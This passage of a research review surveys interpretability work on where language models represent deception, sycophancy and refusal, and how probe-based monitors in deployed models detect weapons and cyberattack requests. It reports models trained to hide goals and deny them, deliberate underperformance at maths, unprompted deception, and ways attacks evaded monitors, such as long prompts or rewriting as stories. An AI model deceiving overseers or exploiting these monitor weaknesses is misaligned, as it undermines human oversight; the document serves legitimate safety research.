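Unverbalised deception is harder to detect because the transcript doesn't reveal the lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another. With the written reasoning removed, the probes separated false denials from true ones with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.997 for five versions and 0.81 to 0.83 for two more. For the eighth, trained to underperform at maths, the AUC was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, so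 the model may not always represent the goal as its own.

A much simpler method did as well on these hidden goals. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. Its median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probes also don't show when the model decided to deceive. They read the activations after the action or the denial, and their scores don't show how much each depth contributes.

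### Does the model use what the probe reads?

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took one of the probes that Long and colleagues used and tested it at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. When the model was instructed to deceive, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed the model's answer on only 18.1% of statements.

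They then broke the probe down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. Feature $i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the activation, where $f_i$ is how strongly it is active and $d_i$ is its direction. If $w$ is the probe's direction, its score is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

The researchers ranked the 16,384 features by $|w^\top d_i|$, which measures how sensitive the probe is to each one. They ranked them again by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

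Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 12.1% of the model's answers. Removing the probe's top 16 changed 6.1%, and removing 16 random ones changed 0.8%. Yet the probe's top features moved its score more than three times as much as the shared ones did, so the probe responds strongly to many features that have little effect on the answer. Removing features chosen by a ranking that also accounted for how active each one was changed 17.6% of answers. A probe can therefore help find what causes the answers if researchers test its features one group at a time.

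Even the influential features don't seem to control lying. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. If these features carried a decision to deceive, removing them should have made the model more truthful. They more likely carry evidence that the statement is true. Tiwari and colleagues ran this test on only one model and one layer, but the result supports the suspicion that these probes detect truth rather than deception.

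In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and told it to answer falsely. At the template tokens between the question and the reply, the logit lens already showed false candidates such as "Sydney". Zeroing the MLPs at those tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth.

Attention from the template tokens to the subject of the question mattered most around layer 10, and attention to words such as "lie" mattered most around layers 11 and 12. The result then reached the last token at about layer 13 (0.41). Most of these tests disabled five neighbouring layers at once, so the layer numbers are uncertain by about two. They are close to those for sycophancy in the same model, where a user's opinion starts to affect the last token at around layer 12.

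Much of the lying depends on a few attention heads. When told to lie, the model did so almost every time on questions it normally answered correctly, but zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced lying to about its normal error rate. With 20 heads zeroed, the model also correctly described Jeff Bezos after a prompt that had previously led it to describe him as a line cook from New Orleans.

This is the best evidence of where an instructed lie forms, but the model lies only because the prompt tells it to. If the word "lie" can't reach the later tokens, the model answers honestly, just as it would answer in English if an instruction to reply in French couldn't reach them. The experiments by Huan and colleagues show where the model carries out an instruction to lie, which may be quite different from where it would choose to deceive without one.

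### Deception that no prompt asks for

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put four reasoning models in situations where deception is advantageous, such as bluffing at cards or selling a used car with hidden defects, without prompting them to deceive. At selected points in a model's written reasoning, they sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. If 10 of the 50 continuations sampled just before a sentence end in deception, and 30 of the 50 sampled just after it do, that sentence has raised the probability of deception by 0.4. They call any rise of more than 0.3 a commitment point.

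Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive runs contained such a point, depending on the model. On average it came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. Classifiers based on the words alone could barely predict these points in an unfamiliar situation, with AUCs of at most 0.544. Classifiers using the final layer's activations reached 0.65 to 0.71, and those using attention patterns reached 0.64 to 0.73.

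Merrill and Srivastava also patched between 8 and 128 attention heads, depending on the model, with activations from an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They chose the heads using only the card game, but the patch still lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77% in the other four situations. Some of what they count as deception may be error. In a maze game, for example, they count any advice that isn't on a shortest route as deceptive. Their commitment point is a position in the text rather than a layer.

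In these experiments, no layer can determine whether a run will be honest or deceptive while the model is still processing the prompt. The researchers kept only situations in which the same model produced both an honest and a deceptive run. Both runs start from the same prompt, so their activations are identical at every layer until random sampling picks a different token.

Shkolnikov makes the same argument with a guessing game. With sampling off, a model told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE" reaches the same state every time. If sampling is then turned on for the final question, the model can reveal a different number in each run, so the earlier state can't have fixed the number. Likewise, activations on the prompt can make deception more likely, but they can't contain a choice that differs between runs of the same prompt.

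Studies have found depths at which a probe can read deception or an instruction to lie takes effect, but none has yet shown a depth at which a model decides to deceive. Merrill and Srivastava's paired continuations would allow a direct test. Researchers could copy the full state at the commitment sentence from an honest continuation into a deceptive one, one layer at a time, and find the first layer at which this keeps the rest of the run honest.

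## Do the depths agree across models and methods?

The depths found for sycophancy, refusal and deception come mostly from separate studies, each with its own models, prompts and measurements. When two studies find different depths, the cause could be the model, the behaviour or the method. Four studies from 2026 narrow down the cause by each applying one design to three to seven models. In most cases, steering works best somewhere in the middle half of the network, while the most accurate probe can be at almost any depth.

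### Seven behaviours in four models

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) searched for the best steering layer in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj took the average difference between a layer's activations on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that don't, then added multiples of this difference while the model chose between two such answers. The best layer was the one where adding and subtracting the difference changed the choice most.

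| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Mistral 7B (32) | Qwen2.5 7B (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Accepting correction or shutdown | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
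| Range of relative depth | 0.35–0.42 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.63–0.70 |

Raj calculated the depths in the last row by dividing each layer's number, counting from 0, by the last layer's number. This makes them up to 0.03 higher than dividing by the total number of layers would.

The depth depends more on the model than on the behaviour. Within one model, the depths for the seven behaviours differ by at most 0.13 of the model's total depth, while every behaviour occurs at least 0.15 later in Qwen2.5 than in any other model. The three models that agree have the same number of layers and the same width, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general rule than agreement among three unrelated designs would be.

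In Llama 3.1, sycophancy peaks at layer 16, just before the layer where Chen and colleagues saw answer retrieval begin. The match is suggestive, but the sycophancy questions concern politics and AI research rather than facts. Raj also lists a single layer for each case without an error margin, so the three-layer gap between sycophancy and refusal could be noise.

The seven behaviours may also peak together because the model responds most to any learned direction at this depth. Raj steered for one behaviour while measuring another, with the push fixed at 20% of the residual stream's typical length. On average, the other behaviour's score changed by about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42, but only by 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths. Random directions had almost no effect. Still, because so many behaviours share the same best steering layer, it is poor evidence that the model decides whether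 to refuse or agree there.

Steering also reduced general ability. After fixing the layer, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests within a limit, then checked the result on new questions. A limit of 1 percentage point ruled out steering for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Only 9 of the other 24 remained effective and within the limit on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Across all the chosen settings, steering changed the probability of the targeted answer by a modest 0.124 on average.

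Abilities outside those three tests declined more. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by an average of 10.24 points, although the test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%.

A layer where steering works for a choice between two answers may also fail in free writing. When the models wrote their own replies, steering both raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It reduced refusal but did not increase it, and steering hallucination in either direction made it slightly worse.

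Very late layers can be harder to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) amplified single sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal and counted how many failed to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points at any strength they tried. In Gemma-2-9B, 3% failed at a relative depth of 0.48 and 46% at 0.86. In Llama-3.1-8B, none failed at 0.47 or 0.72. They didn't test Llama as deep as 0.86, so the two results don't conflict. Some of Gemma's failures may be due to the cap on steering strength, which allows a smaller push relative to the residual stream where the stream's norm is larger.

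### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on three models that accept text, sound and images, using emotions such as joy and anger. Counting from 0, the best probe layer was layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, layer 25 of 32 in Phi-4-Multimodal and layer 10 of 36 in MiniCPM-o-4.5 (1.00, 0.81 and 0.29 as fractions of the last layer's number). Steering worked best at layers 20, 15 and 19 respectively (0.74, 0.48 and 0.54).

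Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering depth is stable across architectures and the best probing depth isn't, but three models are too few to establish that. Three depths chosen at random would fall within a band 0.26 wide about one time in six, and more often if steering rarely works at either end of a network. The MiniCPM result is also doubtful, because steering at four layers from 14 to 27 had no clear effect, so the model's best single layer may be only slightly better than the others.

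The evidence against steering at the best probe layer is stronger, at least in Qwen. Steering at layer 27 raised the probability that a separate classifier gave to joy by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15. The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold difference, compares layer 27 with four earlier layers steered together, so the sevenfold difference between single layers is a fairer comparison. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so steering there can't affect any later processing of the current token.

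For Qwen, Wang and colleagues trained probes on sounds or images and tested them on text. The best layer is therefore the one where emotion looks most alike across the three kinds of input, which may not be the layer where emotion in text is easiest to detect.

They explain the gap between the two peaks with a simple formula. Steering should work where a layer already holds the information and enough layers remain to act on it:

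$$\mathrm{steer}(\ell) \propto \max(0,\, a_\ell - \theta)\cdot\max(0,\, \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, $\ell_{\max}$ is the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds fitted to each model. The formula gives layer 20 for Qwen, which is correct, and layer 16 for Phi-4, where the true peak was 15. For MiniCPM it gives layer 10 instead of 19. Matching one peak is easy with two fitted thresholds, so the two successes are weak evidence for the formula and the failure on MiniCPM matters more. The idea is still plausible, and it fits the weak effect at Qwen's last layer.

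*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured probing and steering at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The concepts were truthfulness (whether an answer to a question is true) and the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews. The table shows some of the Llama results. The steering columns give the change in log-probability in favour of true answers and of positive words.

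| Relative depth | Truthfulness: probe AUC | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe AUC | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 0.3125 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 0.4375 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 0.5 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 0.625 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

From a depth of 0.375 upward, each probe's AUC varied by at most 0.04 in all three models. The effect of steering depended much more on depth. For truthfulness, it peaked at a depth of 0.31 in Llama and 0.44 in the other two models, and it nearly disappeared in Llama's late layers. For sentiment, it peaked at 0.5 in Gemma and 0.875 in Llama and Qwen, well outside the band that Wang and colleagues propose.

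The best steering depth probably differs between the two concepts because the researchers measured success differently for each. For sentiment, they looked at whether the very next word was positive, and steering in late layers can raise the scores of words like "great" almost directly. For truthfulness, they compared whole answers, whose wording depends on the question. The best steering depth therefore depends on the model, the concept and the outcome measure.

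The direction of the push matters as well as the layer. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two classes' average activations and $\Sigma_W$ describes how much activations vary within a class. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is just the mean difference. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives less weight to components that vary a lot within a class, since they are unreliable for telling the classes apart.

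Suppose true and false answers differ by 1 in each of two components, but the variance within a class is 1 in the first and 9 in the second. With $\lambda = 0$, the probe's direction is proportional to $(1, 1/9)$. Steering along it hardly changes the second component, even if later layers rely on both equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions were. This may partly explain why steering along a probe's direction often fails, as it did in most of the Pythia models that Xun studied.

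### Why a flat curve has no reliable best layer

When a probe performs almost equally well at many layers, chance largely determines which layer scores highest. Suppose a probe's true AUC is 0.92 at layers 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 of a 32-layer model. A researcher tests it on a limited set of questions and gets 0.918, 0.921, 0.919, 0.924 and 0.917, so layer 24 looks best.

If the errors are of similar size at every layer, each of the five layers is equally likely to rank first on a new set of questions. Two researchers would then name different layers 80% of the time. Their answers would be 6.4 layers apart on average, or a fifth of the network. More data wouldn't help, because even tiny errors determine the order when the true values are equal.

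A small real advantage is also easy to miss. If layer 16 is truly better than layer 24 by 0.003, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.004, layer 24 will still score higher about 30% of the time.

A range of layers with an error margin is a better way to report such a curve. Sadeghi and Becker also trained probes to predict whether a model would get a factual question right in any of six attempts. In Llama, AUC peaked at 0.921 at layer 28 of 32 (95% interval 0.913 to 0.929), but layer 14 scored 0.915 (0.906 to 0.923). Every layer they tested from 12 to 28 was within 0.01 of the best, while layer 4 scored only 0.782. Naming only layer 28 would wrongly suggest that the information arrives near the end of the network.

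Checking whether intervals overlap is a rough test, because all the layers were tested on the same questions and their errors are partly shared. Resampling the questions many times and counting how often each layer ranks first would be more precise. Zhao and colleagues found that detecting a conflict peaked at layer 14 and predicting its outcome peaked at layer 16. That two-layer gap needs this kind of check before anyone treats it as an order of events.

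The flat-curve problem may also explain much of the widest disagreement among the four studies. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began its answer, whether it would get a trivia question wrong. The probes worked best at 9% of the depth in GPT-2 Small, 25% in Pythia-6.9B, 45% in Pythia-160M, 47% in Pythia-1.4B, 59% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. In a seventh model, Pythia-410M, they worked best at the embedding layer, a result the researchers suspect could come from an error in their pipeline.

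Roy and colleagues describe this as systematic variation with size and architecture. But their probes' best AUCs were only 0.58 to 0.73, and some of the groups were small. GPT-2 Small answered only 66 of the 500 questions (13.2%) correctly, so an AUC near 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, several times larger than in the study by Sadeghi and Becker. Errors of that size could easily move the best layer across much of a network. The range from 9% to 85% is therefore weak evidence that these models represent errors at different depths.

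Steering gave a clearer result. Roy and colleagues pushed each model along its hallucination direction at six strengths, and none corrected a wrong answer. The layer or direction may have been wrong, or the models may simply not have stored the answers. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering towards "unknown" rarely corrected errors either, but it did produce more "don't know" responses. Their rate rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, and by 2 to 5 points when it repeated the same wrong answer.

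### When the model reasons before it answers

A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for every token, so each step of the computation has both a layer and a position in the text. Layer $\ell$ can read earlier positions only as they were after layer $\ell-1$. If layer 25 computes a result at one token, layers 1 to 25 can't read that result at later tokens unless the model writes it down, which sends it back through the early layers. We therefore need both layer and position to describe when the model settles on an answer.

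In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answer from different layers and token positions in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Ordinary probes on single tokens barely beat chance. Probes that combined information from all the tokens so far worked in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's.

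On MMLU, which mostly requires recall, the probe could often predict the answer from the first step. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 replies, it gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step onward. On GPQA-Diamond's harder science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning continued.

The researchers compared this with another model that tried to infer the answer from the written reasoning alone. In DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two methods' rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so easy and hard questions differed less.

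Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested the output instead of using a probe, by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. Its position again depended more on the model than on the task.

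They then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to see which part the answer depended on. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the changes came after the jump, but had only the damaged part when they came before it. The study also left out questions that the model answered correctly without any reasoning, so it provides little evidence about answers that are settled from the start.

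*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes predicted with more than 90% accuracy, before the first reasoning token, whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool such as a search function. Steering along that early signal could reverse the decision, so the early state influences the outcome. Steering also usually made the reasoning longer. However, the probes became much less accurate during the reasoning, so an early reading can't substitute for one taken later.

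Multi-step calculations behave differently. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers gave grade-school maths problems to Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and asked for the answer after each step. The models already had the answer after the first step in under 5% of the problems they eventually got right. A model can recall a fact or choose a tool in one pass through its layers, but it may need to write down intermediate results to finish a long calculation.

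Early commitment can also preserve a mistake. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined questions about images that a model answered wrongly. At the start of the reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead on average. By the end of the first quarter, the wrong option had overtaken it, and it stayed ahead for the rest of the reasoning. Such a mistake would look like ordinary retrieval of the wrong answer if we measured across layers only at the final token.

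Layer depth still describes what happens within each reasoning step. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, that the layers important for maths are largely fixed before a model learns to reason at length. For reasoning models, a useful measurement of where the model commits to context or stored knowledge needs to include both a layer and a point in the reasoning.

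### How much is known about large models

Almost all the depth comparisons come from small models. Raj tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Sadeghi and Becker went up to 12 billion. Wang and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether their steering band holds at 70 billion. Csordás and colleagues reported that Qwen models match at equal relative depth, but they also compared only models up to 14 billion.

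There are a few results for models of around 70 billion parameters. The refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues selected were at relative depths of about 0.26 in Llama 2 70B, 0.31 in Llama 3 70B and 0.78 in Qwen 72B. Qwen's was the deepest, as in Raj's comparison. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered little for deception probes in Llama-3.3-70B. Above 100 billion parameters, the results from Boppana and colleagues are among the very few that distinguish between depths. Hollinsworth and colleagues also probed Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, but combined several layers into one score.

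Model size does seem to affect how early in the text a probe can read the answer. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained on its outputs. On MMLU, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe for the full model was accurate almost immediately. Results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar to one another. Larger models probably know more of the answers already and need less reasoning to reach them.

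A probe could read the answer at different depths in the two largest models, after a quarter of GPT-OSS's layers and half of DeepSeek-R1's. Finding where the answer becomes transferable would require patching these models one layer at a time, at several points in their reasoning.

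## Aiming monitors and interventions at chosen layers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to monitor models that serve the public. Anthropic's probe reads every layer, while Google DeepMind developed its probes on one layer halfway through the model. For these monitors, the choice of layer seems to matter less than how they combine scores across layers and tokens. The choice of layer matters much more for interventions, and evidence of where a model holds information often doesn't predict where changing that information will work.

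### Monitors for deployed models

Anthropic's monitor looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system with two stages. A linear probe scores every token as the model processes the prompt and writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

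$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe reads the activations of all the layers, joined into one vector. The researchers tested it on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

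Most layers may still contain the information. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that single-layer probes for bioweapons requests performed about equally well until the final layer. Both results make sense if probes at different layers make partly different mistakes, because a probe that reads all the layers can then correct some of those mistakes. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise combined six depths in their deception probes.

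Reading every layer also takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. An all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports a computing overhead of about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first version of the system.

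The evidence that the probe made the system safer is weaker. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against an older two-stage system without a probe. At the older system's rate, attackers would have found fewer than two in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. On the fixed set of attacks, however, averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

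Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained only on short prompts and tested on longer ones, some with more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent. The weighted error also includes several other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

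| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.04 |

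The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt describe an attack and score 5 each, while all the others score −1. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 if there were no attack. An attention probe weights some tokens more than others, but in a long prompt the many harmless tokens can still outweigh the few that describe an attack. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe instead takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

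All three probes read the same layer, so the improvement on long prompts came entirely from changing the probe. The researchers didn't compare layers, and they list the lack of an all-layer probe as a limitation. Still, averaging over a prompt of 900,000 tokens would dilute a 100-token attack whichever layer the probe read.

The preferred probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. Passing the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the preferred probe missed 42% of them and the Flash classifier missed 21%.

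Each of these probes looks for one type of harm that its developers chose in advance. Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, which could reveal problems that nobody trained a probe to find. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary defence. The tools are becoming more important because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

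Any of these monitors can lose accuracy when a model's training changes or the model receives new kinds of input. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

### Pushing at one layer or at several

A probe can work at many depths, but the effect of an intervention at a single layer may disappear before it reaches the output. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) showed this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Stories in Space*. They gave the model short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They also trained probes to predict these ratings from the model's activations on the story alone.

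They then steered the model along the happiness probe's direction at layer 8 of 32. Probes at the next few layers showed more happiness, but the effect soon faded and the model's rating didn't change. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. It may also have happened because later layers use a different direction from the one the probe found. Steering at eight layers applies eight pushes instead of one, so a fair comparison would need to match the total size of the pushes.

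Steering at a single layer worked when the researchers used the difference between average activations instead of the probe's direction, which supports the idea that the direction caused the earlier failure. Sadeghi and Becker also found that the best steering directions were usually closer to this difference than the best probing directions were. *Stories in Space* therefore doesn't show that steering always requires several layers. A developer whose single-layer steering fails should try a different direction before adding more layers.

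Steering along the difference in averages also had less effect on emotions other than the target, though its largest effect on the target emotion was smaller. With either method, steering towards one emotion could change related ones. For example, steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings of anger. Similarly, a safety intervention meant to make a model less sycophantic could also make it less willing to accept valid corrections.

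Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it can be used to steer the model. That would help explain why a feature can be easy to read but have little effect on the model's output.

### Steering the choice of source with sparse features

SpARE, Zhao and colleagues' method for knowledge conflicts, changes a small set of features instead of pushing along one direction. It applies a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream at the last prompt token. The researchers compare runs where the model followed the context with runs where it used stored knowledge, and keep the features that best predict which source it used. In Gemma-2-9B, these make up less than 0.05% of the features in the six edited layers.

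Suppose the goal is to make the model answer from stored knowledge. Let $z_i$ be the current value of feature $i$, $c_i$ its average when the model follows the context, and $m_i$ its average when the model uses stored knowledge. SpARE sets $c_i$ to zero for features that don't favour the context and $m_i$ to zero for those that don't favour stored knowledge. It then calculates how much of each feature to remove and how much to add:

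$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\, c_i) \qquad z_i^+ = \max(m_i - z_i,\, 0)$$

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(g(z^+) - g(z^-)\big)$$

Here $g$ converts features back into a residual-stream vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. If a context feature has an average of 3, SpARE removes 3 when its current value is 5 and removes 2 when its current value is 2. If a stored-knowledge feature has an average of 4, SpARE adds 3 when its current value is 1 and adds nothing when its current value is 6.

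The table shows the percentage of NQSwap questions on which each model gave the answer from the desired source. "Prompt examples" means the prompt included worked examples of conflicts resolved in the desired way.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, stored | Llama-3-8B, context | Gemma-2-9B, stored | Gemma-2-9B, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 42.7 | 26.3 | 46.0 |
| Adding one direction | 37.9 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 46.9 |
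| Prompt examples | 43.7 | 73.4 | 43.1 | 70.2 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 73.8 |

SpARE had the best results, but it beat prompt examples by at most 4.3 points in these tests. Its lead was larger on a second dataset, Macnoise, when the goal was to follow the context. Llama-3-8B did so 92.2% of the time with SpARE, up from 69.4% without it, but 51.8% of the time with prompt examples. Getting a model to ignore the context was harder on both datasets, and every method produced the stored answer less than half the time.

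These results come from editing several layers at once. When Zhao and colleagues edited one layer at a time, edits worked best in the middle layers, roughly where their probes detected a conflict most accurately. Minder and colleagues also used a single direction in the middle of the network to control the choice between context and stored knowledge.

However, the features seem to do more than select a source, and may also carry information about the conflict and the answer. When the researchers removed the unwanted source's features without adding the desired source's, the model gave neither answer. When they only added the desired source's features, the model did worse than with no steering. Editing layer 15 towards stored knowledge also made it immediately harder for a probe to detect that the passage conflicted with that knowledge.

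### Contrasting early and late layers

DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses depth without editing any activations. It assumes that later layers add much of a model's factual knowledge, so it favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the output. In simplified form, the score of a token $x$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \log q_L(x) - \log q_m(x)$$

where $q_L$ is the token's probability at the output and $q_m$ is its probability under the logit lens at an earlier layer $m$. For each new token, DoLa uses the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. It considers only tokens that are already fairly probable at the output.

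Suppose "London" has a probability of 0.3 at the earlier layer and 0.4 at the output, while "Paris" rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding would favour "London". DoLa chooses "Paris" because its probability grew sixfold, while that of "London" grew by a factor of only 1.3. Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised the original LLaMA models' scores by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

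DoLa did much worse on knowledge conflicts. Zhao and colleagues tested it in 12 comparisons across three models and two datasets. The desired source was stored knowledge in half of them and the context in the other half. DoLa beat ordinary decoding in only 2 of the 12, both times by less than the variation between runs. In Gemma-2-9B, it cut the share of answers drawn from the context on NQSwap from 46.0% to 15.9% without increasing the share drawn from stored knowledge.

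Chuang and colleagues designed DoLa to improve factual accuracy, so this doesn't refute their original result, but it does show a problem with assuming that late layers mostly add facts. Halawi and colleagues found that late attention layers in GPT-J copied false labels from the prompt. If late layers add a false answer, DoLa will tend to amplify it.

### Training only selected parts

The 2024 paper *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* applied a similar idea to training. Its method, pinpoint tuning, identifies a small set of components, less than 5% of the total, that strongly affect sycophancy, and fine-tunes only those. This reduced sycophancy at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, with less damage to the model's general abilities.

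The smaller side effects are a good reason to use the method, but they don't show that sycophancy is determined in those components, because training fewer parameters anywhere limits what can change in the model. The important comparison is with an equally large set of components chosen at random from similar depths. The selected set may also be specific to one kind of pressure. For example, the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues removed only partly overlapped with the heads that mattered for "Are you sure?".

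### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Many interventions rely on the assumption that the layers important for a behaviour are the best ones to change. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "France", so that the model can no longer give the right answer. They then restore the original activations at a chosen layer and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that information about the fact passes through that layer.

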